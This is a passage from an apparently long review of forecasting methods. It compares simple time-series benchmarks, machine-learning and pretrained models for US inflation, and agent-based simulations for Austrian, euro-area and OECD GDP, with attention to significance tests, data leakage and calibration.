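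A simple calculation supports the second answer. Suppose a tutoring programme reaches a random half of children and raises their grades by 0.2 standard deviations. Knowing who received it explains only 1 percent of the variance in grades, so it would barely improve a model's score in the Challenge. A randomised trial with a few thousand children could still detect the effect, and a school might think the programme worth paying for. The low scores therefore do not refute the 750 articles, but they also do not support any claim in them that a theory explains most of the differences in how children turn out.

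PreFer gives some support to both of the other answers. People's plans predicted births better than everything else that demographers had measured, and Sivak and colleagues infer that intentions sum up influences that neither source records, which is an example of incomplete understanding. Their simulation of conception is a small version of the theory that the third answer requires, because it estimates in advance how wrong even a perfectly informed forecaster would be. Lundberg and colleagues want more models of such limits. To build one for school grades, researchers would first have to estimate how often a parent dies or a child moves to the basement with a video game, and how far grades fall when that happens.

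## Inflation: machine learning against simple time-series models

Central banks raise interest rates when they expect prices to rise too fast. The effect on prices takes a year or more to build up, so the banks have to act on forecasts of inflation. Ciganda and colleagues could train a network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, but a forecaster of American inflation has only one history to learn from. That history is a few hundred months long and contains very few large surges, although the forecaster can use over a hundred economic series as predictors. Economists long doubted that any model could reliably beat a forecast that inflation would stay at its current rate.

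### Five benchmarks

That forecast is called the random walk. If π is the rise in prices over the past twelve months, the forecast for *h* months ahead is

$$\hat\pi_{t+h} = \pi_t.$$

The first-order autoregression, or AR(1), lets inflation drift back towards its average. Least squares estimates its two coefficients from past data:

$$\hat\pi_{t+h} = a + b\,\pi_t.$$

The Phillips curve adds unemployment, on the theory that prices rise faster when workers are scarce. In the version below, *u* is the unemployment rate and *u*\* is its average over the previous five years:

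$$\hat\pi_{t+h} = a + b_1\pi_t + b_2(u_t - u^*_t).$$

Suppose inflation is 4 percent and unemployment is 4 percent, down from an average of 6. The random walk forecasts 4 percent. An AR(1) with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8 forecasts 3.7 percent. A Phillips curve with the same two coefficients and *b*₂ = −0.3 forecasts 4.3 percent.

In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported that a random walk had forecast American inflation between 1984 and 2000 at least as well as several Phillips curves. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) trace serious doubt about forecasting with the Phillips curve to this result.

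Two other econometric benchmarks, the vector autoregression and its Bayesian version, use many series at once. A vector autoregression forecasts every series from the past values of all of them. With 126 series and six months of history for each, every equation has 757 coefficients, more than the months of data available to estimate them. The Bayesian version starts from a prior assumption, typically that each series depends on its own last value and very little on the others, and departs from it only as far as the data support. This shrinks the coefficients much as ridge regression does.

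A factor model first combines the series into a few weighted averages, called factors. These capture most of the series' common movement because employment, factory output and orders tend to rise and fall together. The forecaster then regresses inflation on its own past values and these factors.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

One model will nearly always have a lower error than another, even when the two are equally good. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the usual test for this in 1995. For each month it takes the difference between the two models' squared errors,

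$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2,$$

and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\big)/N}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* months apart. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The covariances matter because long-range forecasts overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months, so a surprise in the summer affects the errors of both. Suppose the average difference is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 2 over 200 forecasts. The statistic would be 1.4 if the forecasts were independent. But if each error is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises, the overlap makes the standard error nearly three times as large, and the statistic falls to about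 0.5. Two hundred monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead therefore contain far less evidence than 200 independent forecasts would.

### Which ingredient helped

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) made the case for machine learning much stronger. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, they forecast American inflation with a large number of predictors, comparing the lasso, ridge regression, factor models, random forests and several ways of averaging models with simple benchmarks such as the random walk. The machine-learning models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than the benchmarks, and the random forest beat every other method. Medeiros and colleagues attributed its success to the way it selects variables and to nonlinear relations between inflation and past economic conditions.

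Comparing whole methods cannot easily separate these two explanations, because a random forest differs from an autoregression in several ways at once. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) forecasts five economic variables at five horizons over almost 40 years, using FRED-MD, a monthly database of American series. To separate the explanations, it starts with two standard models, an autoregression and a factor model, and changes one ingredient at a time.

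| Ingredient | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Random forests and another flexible method in place of straight lines | Large gains for all five variables, especially at long horizons |
| Penalty | Lasso, ridge and a mixture of the two in place of factors | No improvement on the factor model |
| Choice of settings | Cross-validation or information criteria | Ordinary K-fold cross-validation and one standard criterion did best on average |
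| Measure of fit | A loss that ignores small errors in place of squared error | Rarely useful and usually harmful |

To measure each effect, they regressed the scaled squared errors on indicators for each model's ingredients, with a separate constant for every combination of variable, horizon and month. A month that was hard to forecast therefore counted equally against all models. With two models and one ingredient, this amounts to a Diebold-Mariano test.

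The nonlinear methods improved forecasts most when economic uncertainty was high, when credit was tight and when housing bubbles burst. A linear model fitted mainly to calm years describes such periods badly. Using many data series also helped, especially at longer horizons. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore advised forecasters to compress the data into factors and fit a nonlinear model to them.

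Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used K-fold cross-validation only to choose settings, and measured accuracy on later months. Their support for it therefore may not conflict with the labour ministry's experience, where random folds leaked a recession into the training data. If leakage lowers the measured error of every combination of settings by a similar amount, the best combination can still rank first. Other forecasters avoid the risk by testing settings on past months in order. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) describes doing this for boosted trees, averaging 48 absolute errors for each combination and keeping the one with the lowest average.

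### Revised data and pretraining on the future

Both of these studies tested models on past data, and two kinds of leakage are especially hard to avoid in such tests.

The first problem comes from data revisions, which can go on for months or years. The first estimate of US economic growth in early 2022 was −1.4 percent at an annual rate, the second was −1.5 and the third −1.6. Those revisions were smaller than usual, since revisions to growth average more than one percentage point. Consumer price figures change little after publication, so the problem in forecasting inflation lies mainly in predictors such as employment and output. Forecasters avoid it by testing on data vintages, the figures as they stood on past dates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps in its ALFRED archive.

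The second kind comes from pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models. Developers train one large network on many thousands of series from different fields. Given the past values of a series it was not tuned for, the network predicts the values that follow, much as a language model continues a text. The training data may include the outcomes used in the test. For example, a network trained in 2025 may have processed the inflation rates of 2022, so an accurate "forecast" of them could come from memorization.

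Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici reported in 2024 that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower squared errors than those of professional forecasters at most horizons. Such a test cannot rule out that the model had learned the outcomes from text written after the forecast dates.

### A small model trained on invented histories

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a pretrained model that avoids both kinds of leakage. It has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, which they regard as the strongest available model of this type. They train it as follows:

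1. They pretrain the network once on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, spikes and sudden shifts. No real data enter at this stage, which takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor.
2. For each month in the test, they take the data vintage of that month and fit factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions and simple autoregressions to it.
3. They use these models to simulate artificial economic histories, each 400 months long, and make others by rearranging blocks of the real vintage. This gives 2,100 histories.
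4. They tune the network on these histories for about nine minutes and then make the forecasts.

A fair test was possible because tuning took little time and could be repeated for about 300 months between August 1999 and December 2024. The test compared forecasts of 123 American series with the figures published about six months later. It left out the first half of 2020, when the pandemic produced extreme values.

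MACROCAST had a lower error than the AR(1) for about 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon, but its typical lead was small. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by the AR(1)'s for the median series, so values below 1 are better than the AR(1).

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
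| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST reduced the typical error by about 3 percent one month ahead and by half a percent one year ahead. One month ahead, it was the only model whose improvement was significant at the 10 percent level for more than half of the series. The two econometric models with many predictors were no better than the AR(1) beyond the first month.

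The 18 price series show the same pattern. MACROCAST's error was 3.8 percent lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead, and Chronos-2 did slightly better. From three months onwards, MACROCAST's lead was about 0.2 percent. The lead shrank partly because the models were forecasting the change in the monthly inflation rate, which is close to unpredictable several months ahead. Forecasts of the inflation rate over a whole year leave more room for improvement.

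Other series gave larger gains. For the number of people in work, MACROCAST's error was 25 percent lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 10 percent lower a year ahead. Chronos-2 was best for housing, where its error a year ahead was 24 percent lower than the AR(1)'s, compared with 8 percent for MACROCAST. Chronos-2 appeared in 2025, after the end of the test period, so the test doesn't show whether its lead on housing comes from its larger training collection or from having the outcomes in its training data.

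MACROCAST's gains were largest around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 financial crisis, while the AR(1) was hard to beat in calm years. This timing agrees with what Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found about nonlinear methods. In 2022 and 2023, when the central bank's interest rate rose steadily, the AR(1) forecast that rate more accurately than MACROCAST did.

### Joining econometric and pretrained models

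MACROCAST is itself a hybrid, because its designers tune it mostly on histories produced by econometric models. In an earlier comparison, Carriero and colleagues found that hybrids of the two kinds of model were consistently more accurate than either kind alone.

Simply retraining a large model on economic data works less well. Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two co-authors reported in 2026 that Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average, with most of the advantage coming in crises. When they tuned Chronos-2 on a short sample of economic data, its forecasts got worse for most variables and horizons. They attributed this to overfitting, since tuning on a few hundred months of data can overwrite general patterns the model learned from other series.

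*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) puts a neural network inside an econometric model. That model is an autoregression in which inflation returns to a slowly moving trend, and the network uses 122 economic indicators to determine how the trend moves. Montes-Galdón estimated one version of the trend to fit current inflation and another to predict inflation over the following twelve months.

He then tested the model on the surge in American inflation after the pandemic, re-estimating it every month from December 2020 to November 2023. The table covers twelve quarterly forecasts of average inflation over the next year. Errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

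| Forecast | While inflation rose (early 2021 to mid-2022) | While it fell (mid-2022 to late 2023) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median professional forecaster | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Neural-network trend, forward-looking version | 2.2 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Autoregression on the last twelve months | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Trend model without economic indicators | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

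In early 2021 the professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2 percent over the next year. The network forecast close to 4 percent, and actual inflation was 7.3 percent. The professionals were much more accurate once inflation began to fall, while the network still forecast about 8 percent in the third quarter of 2022.

Over the whole period the network was about as accurate as a plain autoregression with twelve lags. Its probability forecasts were better, but mostly not significantly better than the autoregression's. Twelve overlapping forecasts from one episode are also very little evidence. The network also had an advantage over the professionals because its designer knew about the surge when he chose its structure and used data as revised by September 2026.

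The network may still have captured something that the autoregression misses. It responded more than proportionally to the labour market in 2020 and 2021. This would be expected if very scarce labour raised prices faster than a linear Phillips curve allows. A linear version of the model produced a trend more than twice as volatile from month to month, and its probability forecasts were less accurate.

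### Gradient boosting at six and twelve months

Agyekum and Obese forecast twelve-month inflation with eight models, using US data from 2000 to 2026. They did this twice, first with the figures available at the time and then with today's revised figures. They re-estimated every model each month on the data up to that point. The machine-learning models and one ordinary regression used nine features: inflation in each of the latest three months, unemployment and its gap from the five-year average, growth in jobs and in GDP, a second measure of inflation, and the gap between long and short interest rates.

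These are the root mean squared errors, in percentage points, with the data available at the time:

| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| AR(1) | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Regression on all nine features | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |

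No model beat the random walk at three months. At six and twelve months, gradient boosting (boosted trees) had much lower errors than all the other models. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports similar differences by horizon for the United States and the euro area, where simple no-change forecasts did surprisingly well and a random forest that produces probability forecasts improved at longer horizons.

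The test results are weaker than the table suggests. Agyekum and Obese compared four machine-learning models with the Phillips curve at three horizons. Only one of the twelve differences, for gradient boosting at six months, had a p-value below 0.10 (0.097). If all the models were equally accurate, about one of the twelve would fall below 0.10 by chance. Gradient boosting's error at twelve months was a third lower than the Phillips curve's, yet the p-value for the difference was 0.22, which shows how little evidence the overlapping forecasts provide. Agyekum and Obese did not test the machine-learning models against the random walk, which was the stronger benchmark at three and six months.

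Gradient boosting's errors also grew so little with the forecast horizon that the code is worth checking. Errors normally grow with the horizon, and between three and six months the random walk's rose by 60 percent, while gradient boosting's rose by 4 percent. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026), a related study of Canada, has a more extreme version of this pattern. In a period that included an unusual surge in inflation, the error of an autoregressive model grew from 0.49 one month ahead to 3.32 a year ahead, while that of a boosted-tree model grew from 0.92 to 0.94.

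A common programming mistake would produce such figures. In June 2021, a forecaster building a twelve-month model can train only on cases up to June 2020, because later cases have no outcomes yet. If the program also trains on the case from May 2021, it uses inflation in May 2022. The trees can then match June 2021 to the very similar conditions of May and use the May outcome as the forecast. Agyekum states that each model used only data available at the time of the forecast, so this remains a suspicion until someone inspects the code. The reason for the suspicion is that trees forecast by combining past outcomes, so they should do badly on a surge larger than any in their training data.

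Their real-time tests did show this pattern at short horizons. When American inflation peaked at 8.98 percent in 2022, all eight models' forecasts from three months earlier were too low. The random walk came closest, at 8.56 percent, while the random forest predicted 7.29 percent.

Using revised data made little difference to accuracy for most models. The only significant difference between the two runs came from a test statistic of about 394,000, which Agyekum and Obese dismiss as a numerical error. The Diebold-Mariano formula can break down in this way because the covariances in its denominator can add up to zero or less.

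### What feature importance measures

Agyekum and Obese drew their most striking conclusion by comparing which features the random forest used. They measured this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

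Suppose a model forecasts 2 percent inflation with no data for the current month, 3.5 percent with only current inflation, 3 percent with only job growth, and 4 percent with both. Current inflation adds 1.5 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. Job growth adds 1 or 0.5, so its value is 0.75. The two values add up to the full 2 points between the first forecast and the last. Averaging each feature's absolute Shapley value over all forecasts gives a ranking of features.

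Inflation in the price index of personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve prefers to the consumer price index (CPI), changed most in importance. It ranked first of nine features with revised data, with an average value of 0.78, but sixth with the data available at the time, with an average value of 0.04. In the second case, the forest relied on current CPI inflation instead. Agyekum and Obese concluded that the importance of PCE inflation was largely an artefact of using revised data, because early figures were too unreliable to use.

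Their own revision figures suggest another explanation. They compared the first published value of each twelve-month growth rate with the final one:

| Series | Average revision (percentage points) | Standard deviation | Largest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Number of jobs | −0.03 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| PCE price index | 1.44 | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Real GDP | −1.76 | 4.51 | 15.13 |

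An 11-point revision to a yearly inflation rate looks like the effect of rebasing, in which statisticians change the year that an index sets equal to 100. A measurement correction that large is not plausible. Suppose the PCE index stood at 125 a year ago and prices have since risen by 3 percent, to 128.75. If statisticians then adopt a later base year that lowers every value by 6 percent, the new figure is 121. Dividing it by last year's 125, which is still on the old base, gives inflation of −3.2 percent. The final figure is 3 percent, so inflation appears to have been revised up by more than 6 points.

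Real GDP moves in the opposite direction, because measuring output in the higher prices of a later year raises its level. Growth then looks too high at first, and the apparent revision is negative, which matches the signs in the table. Revisions are small for the CPI, which kept the same base throughout, and for the number of jobs, which has no base year.

The sizes of the revisions also fit this explanation. The United States has changed the base year of its national accounts five times since 2000, and each change would distort twelve months, or about one month in five. If those months each had a false revision of 7.5 points and the others had none, the average revision would be 1.5 points and the standard deviation 3.0, close to the reported 1.44 and 3.18.

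Agyekum and Obese used twelve-month growth rates to avoid such breaks, but this works only if both months come from the same vintage. Their formulas for the forest's features meet this condition, but the revision table suggests that at least some calculations did not. If the distorted figures also entered the forest, it ignored PCE inflation because the calculation had corrupted the data, a problem a real forecaster would not have had. The finding needs to be checked by rerunning the forest with both months taken from the same vintage.

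Such rankings are as unstable as the lasso's choice of variables, even without rebasing. CPI and PCE inflation usually move closely together, so a forest can rely on either with little effect on its accuracy. Its three-month error was 0.92 with the original data and 0.90 with the revised data. Montes-Galdón's two network designs were also about equally accurate, but one attributed most of the rise in the forward-looking trend to economic activity and employment, and the other attributed it mainly to the growth of money and credit in 2020. He treated the disagreement as uncertainty about the model.

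### What a central bank can do with these forecasts

The evidence favours simple time-series models for forecasting inflation. A random walk is hard to beat up to three months ahead. Over a year, an autoregression is a strong competitor, and nonlinear models with many predictors seem to help most in unsettled periods. None of these comparisons included an agent-based model.

The bank also has to decide how far to raise interest rates, so it needs forecasts of inflation under different rates. The random walk gives the same forecast whatever the bank does. The larger models include interest rates among their features, but the models' Shapley values do not measure how changing rates would affect inflation. Between June 2022 and June 2023, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply, the group of interest and exchange rates added 0.3 to 0.4 points to Montes-Galdón's forward-looking trend.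 Read causally, this could suggest that higher rates had raised inflation, but he warns that the contributions are statistical attributions and do not identify causes.

The bank's own decisions affect the scores too. If it believes a forecast of 8 percent inflation and raises rates early enough to keep inflation at 4 percent, the forecast has a large error even though it was useful. Past data therefore favour models that predict inflation under the bank's usual response. These data are a weaker guide to what would follow an unusual response, especially if firms and workers change how they set prices and wages when policy changes.

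## GDP: forecasting with a simulated economy of millions of agents

Until recently, researchers could run few agent-based models of a whole economy through forecasting tests like those for inflation, because most simulated an invented country and were checked only for realistic booms and crashes. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) instead simulated Austria, with one agent for every inhabitant. They compared the accuracy of the model's forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, with that of standard econometric models. They call theirs the first agent-based model that can compete with such models.

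### Austria from thirteen tables

The simulated Austria of late 2010 has 8.86 million people, of whom 4.73 million work or look for work. It also has about 611,000 firms in 62 industries, 152,820 public bodies, a banking sector, a central bank and foreign customers. The model leaves out two of the 64 industries in the European classification because they produce almost nothing in Austria.

Nearly all the numbers come from thirteen tables published by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The census gives the number of people outside the labour force, and business records give the number of firms in each industry. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, determine the mix of inputs used to make each product. If furniture makers spend 30 euros on wood for every 100 euros of output, every simulated furniture maker does the same.

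Poledna and colleagues calculated other parameters as ratios of national totals. Total income tax divided by total income gives a rate of 21.3 percent, which every simulated person pays, although real Austrian rates rise with income. Households spend 93.9 percent of their income on consumption, a share calculated in the same way. A few values come from law or banking practice, such as unemployment benefit at 55 percent of the net wage. Others are rough assumptions, such as there being half as many foreign customers as Austrian firms.

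The researchers estimated only a few parameters from past time series. These include the parameters of the equations for exports, imports and government consumption, each a first-order autoregression like the AR(1) for inflation. Exports equal 52 percent of Austrian GDP, so a one-variable regression determines one of the largest influences on the simulated economy.

### What firms, households and banks do

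Hommes and Poledna (2023), in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, give the main rules as equations for a later version that covers the euro area. A firm's output is the smallest of four quantities:

$$Y = \min(Q,\ \beta M,\ \alpha N,\ \kappa K)$$

Here *Q* is the output the firm plans, *M* its materials, *N* its workers and *K* its equipment. Each Greek letter is the output that one unit of the corresponding input can support. A firm with plenty of workers but little wood makes little furniture, because it cannot replace one input with another. Planned output equals last quarter's demand, raised by the growth the firm expects, minus its unsold stock. The firm's price is last quarter's price plus the rise in its costs and the inflation it expects.

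Households spend fixed shares of their expected income on consumption and housing. Banks lend at a fixed margin above the central bank's interest rate and refuse loans to firms that already owe too much. The central bank follows a Taylor rule, a formula that raises its rate when inflation and growth are high.

All these decisions depend on expected growth and inflation, and every agent in the Austrian model expects the same. The agents forecast log output with an AR(1) that they re-estimate each quarter:

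$$\log Y_t = a + b\,\log Y_{t-1}$$

In practice the estimate of *b* is close to 1, so agents forecast that output will grow by about *a*. Firms then plan to produce that much more, and output does grow by about *a* unless they run short of workers, materials or credit. The simulated economy therefore tends to follow the path its agents forecast.

An invented furniture maker shows what happens in one quarter. Last quarter customers wanted 1,000 chairs from it, and it has 25 in stock.

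1. All agents re-estimate their regressions and expect growth of 0.5 percent. The firm plans to make 1,005 − 25, or 980 chairs.
2. The computer draws random shocks to these expectations, to exports, imports and government spending, and to growth and inflation in the euro area.
3. Firms that are short of cash apply for loans. Firms with vacancies then take turns, in random order, to pick from the applicants. Our firm finds its workers.
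4. The firm has wood for only 950 chairs, so it makes 950.
5. Customers arrive in random order, and each draws a firm at random, with better odds for cheap firms and large ones. Some customers may find the shelves empty while other firms cannot sell their stock.
6. Every agent updates its accounts. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt, its lender takes a loss and a new firm replaces it.

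The same accounts give GDP, wages, taxes and profits by industry. A forecast simulates up to twelve quarters in a row. Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each forecast, and 400 or 600 runs gave almost identical results.

### Thirty-nine starting points

They started the model from the state of the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019, and forecast up to three years ahead each time. The strongest theory-based econometric model they compared it with was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type that many central banks use. In a DSGE model, households and firms plan ahead and choose what is best for them, with correct expectations about how the economy works, and random shocks push the economy away from equilibrium. The model is structural because its parameters describe tastes and technology that should stay the same when policy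 changes. The researchers used Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's standard 2007 design, extended to Austria and the rest of the euro area.

The other competing models were statistical: an AR(1) for each series, a vector autoregression of eight series, and a vector error correction model, which also pulls the series back towards their long-run relations. The table gives root mean squared errors for the level of GDP, in percent, calculated from the published percentage differences between models.

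| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| Vector error correction model | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |

For forecasts two or more quarters ahead, the agent-based model had lower errors than the vector autoregression, and at three years its error was about half as large. None of these differences was significant on the Diebold-Mariano test, with p-values between 0.36 and 0.82. Ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods, so a halved error could be due to chance. The vector autoregression is also a weak benchmark, because it had to estimate 72 coefficients from a sample that initially covered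 only 53 quarters.

The AR(1) is the more useful baseline, and the agent-based model's GDP error was within 6 percent of the AR(1)'s at every horizon. This is roughly what one would expect from a simulated economy that grows at the rate its agents forecast with an AR(1). The vector error correction model had the lowest GDP error at all five horizons, but it forecast inflation less accurately than the vector autoregression beyond the first quarter.

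These tests did not include a machine-learning model, so the agent-based model can be compared with one only indirectly, through the AR(1). The pretrained network of Carriero and colleagues was only slightly more accurate than an AR(1) for the typical American series, but the countries and targets differ too much to rank the network against the agent-based model.

The simulation splits GDP by industry, which an AR(1) cannot do. Its forecasts for construction were significantly better than a vector autoregression's at nearly all horizons, but its error for real estate three years ahead was almost four times the vector autoregression's. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate error to the way statisticians estimate rents in the national accounts, which the model does not include.

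They also gave the models the actual future path of exports, imports and government consumption. No forecaster would have these figures, but the exercise tests whether the model responds correctly to changes in them. The simulation's GDP error three years ahead fell from 2.97 to 1.26 percent, and the error of an AR(1) model given the same figures fell from 2.89 to 1.44 percent. Most of the uncertainty about Austrian GDP thus came from these three variables.

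### Tables that arrive years late

Poledna and colleagues used revised data throughout. Austrian input-output tables come out four to five years after the year they describe, so a forecaster at the end of 2010 would have had the table for about 2005 or 2006. The model also uses annual tables for the calendar year in which the forecast starts, so a forecast starting in the first quarter of 2010 relies partly on ratios averaged over the whole of 2010, including the quarters it is supposed to predict.

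This is a form of leakage, and it favours the simulation, because the models it is compared with don't need such tables. The effect is probably small, since the mix of inputs an industry uses changes slowly from year to year. The researchers say they wanted to see how well the model fits Austria, and left a test with data vintages to later work.

### The objection that free rules can fit anything

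Assuming that people choose what is best for them limits how a DSGE modeller can describe their behaviour. Without that assumption, there are countless possible rules of thumb, which the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. Critics of agent-based models add that a simulation with enough rules and parameters can produce almost any pattern, so reproducing the typical patterns of booms and recessions is weak evidence for the model.

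Poledna and colleagues accept the criticism of earlier models and answer it in two main ways. First, they took most parameters from official data, so they could not adjust them to improve the fit, and had the agents learn their forecasting rule from the data. Second, they tested the model on quarters it had not been set up to match, which a model that merely fitted the past would tend to forecast badly.

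These replies defend the parameters better than the form of the rules. The thirteen tables do not show that households spend a fixed share of income, or that shoppers favour large firms. If a government sent every household a single payment of 1,000 euros, households would spend about 939 euros of it under the fixed-share rule. They might spend 200 under another plausible rule, in which people base their spending on their long-run income. When incomes change slowly, both rules match total consumption about equally well, so accurate GDP forecasts in ordinary years do not show which rule to use for the payment. To choose between them, a modeller needs data on what households did with earlier payments.

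### A recession from inside the model

The Austrian test period began after the financial crisis. Hommes and Poledna built a version of the model for the euro area, with one agent for every thousand people or businesses, and tested its forecasts over a period that included the crisis.

Their main addition was a limit on borrowing. A bank lends to a firm only up to a fixed share of the expected market value of the firm's assets. If asset prices fall, firms can borrow and invest less, economic activity slows, and asset prices fall further. The standard DSGE model in the comparison has no financial sector, so it cannot produce this spiral.

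The table shows how much lower each model's GDP error was than an AR(1)'s, in percent. Negative figures mean a larger error.

| Starting quarters | Model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2016 | DSGE | 9.5 | 22.1 | 34.0 | 53.8 | 69.4 |
| | Agent-based | 5.4 | 16.4 | 30.4 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| 2007 to 2008 | DSGE | −20.1 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 39.7 | 50.4 |
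| | Agent-based | −31.6 | −16.6 | −1.5 | 34.6 | 53.8 |

The DSGE model forecast GDP more accurately than Hommes and Poledna's agent-based model up to a year ahead, and the agent-based model was only slightly more accurate at two and three years. In the crisis period, the DSGE model was more accurate at every horizon except the longest. Hommes and Poledna write that their model outperforms the DSGE model and the vector autoregression, which overstates its results for GDP. The agent-based model was much better at forecasting investment two and three years ahead.

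The gains of around 70 percent also come from a weak baseline. The AR(1)'s error for GDP three years ahead was 12.4 percent. Euro-area GDP never changed by that much in any three years of the period, so a forecast of no growth would have had a smaller error. The agent-based model's error was about 3.7 percent. None of its GDP gains over the full period was significant at the 10 percent level, even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

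The most interesting result comes from a single starting point, the end of 2006. Given data only up to then, the simulated euro area fell into a recession without any outside shock, while the DSGE and AR(1) models forecast continued growth. When Hommes and Poledna removed the limit on borrowing, the recession did not occur. The simulated recession was milder than the real one, in which GDP shrank at an annual rate of 11.4 percent in early 2009, because simulated exports kept growing. When they gave the model the actual path of exports, its GDP came very close to the recorded figures.

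This supports their explanation, in which tight credit and collapsing exports together caused the recession. It is weaker evidence that the model could have predicted the crisis in advance, because its designers knew about the crisis when they added a mechanism that produces such crises, and feeding in the actual exports gives the model a large part of the answer. Before relying on it for warnings, a central bank would also need to know how often it forecasts recessions that do not happen. The Bank of Canada has adopted a model based on the Austrian one to complement its existing models.

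### Seven parameters and 38 countries

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* treats the Austrian model's lack of adjustable parameters as a limitation. It rebuilds the model for the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The new version adds a housing market and groups people into households with different incomes and wealth, but it reduces the number of industries to 18 and uses one agent for every thousand in the real economy.

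They then calibrated seven parameters. Three are switches that determine whether a firm adjusts the common growth forecast to its own situation, whether strong demand for its product affects its price, and whether its own costs do. The other four set the stock of unsold goods it aims for, and how far shortages of workers, materials and equipment restrain its plans. The calibration went as follows:

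1. For each of the eight combinations of switches, they drew a million random sets of the other four parameters, ran the simulation with each, and recorded the results.
2. They trained a neural network on these runs to infer the parameters from the results, as Lopes Alves and colleagues did for the labour market.
3. They gave the network the real average growth rates of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013. It returned a range of plausible values for each parameter.
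4. They kept the combination of switches with the lowest forecasting error over those years.

The calibration turned off all three switches in all 38 countries, so firms raised prices in line with a common inflation forecast and ignored their own costs and demand. This removed some of the differences between firms that are a main reason for simulating them individually. In the calibrated model, firms also gave shortages of workers and equipment only about half weight when making plans. The Austrian model, in which such shortages fully limit a firm's target, may therefore hold back growth too much.

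The test used 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017 and forecasts of up to three years. In 33 of the 38 countries, the calibrated model had lower errors than the Austrian design for all five series. The introduction and conclusion extend this result to the AR(1), but the results section gives the count only for the Austrian design. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. About 65 percent favoured the calibrated model, and the rest favoured the Austrian design, in which nothing was calibrated.

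Three features of the test could make the improvement look larger than it is. All the starting quarters fall in the same five fairly calm years, during which the 38 economies moved partly together, so they provide much less evidence than 38 independent trials would. The researchers also scored single runs and took the median error, whereas Poledna and colleagues averaged the runs before scoring them. Scoring single runs penalises a model whose runs vary widely, even when their average is accurate. Finally, the researchers chose the seven parameters because these seemed to improve forecasts most. If they judged this on the test years, the choice used information that a real forecaster would not have had.

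Even so, this is the best evidence so far that calibration helps these models. Calibration also revives the old objection, because each parameter a modeller can tune makes the holdout test more important.

### Can one input-output table replace all of this?

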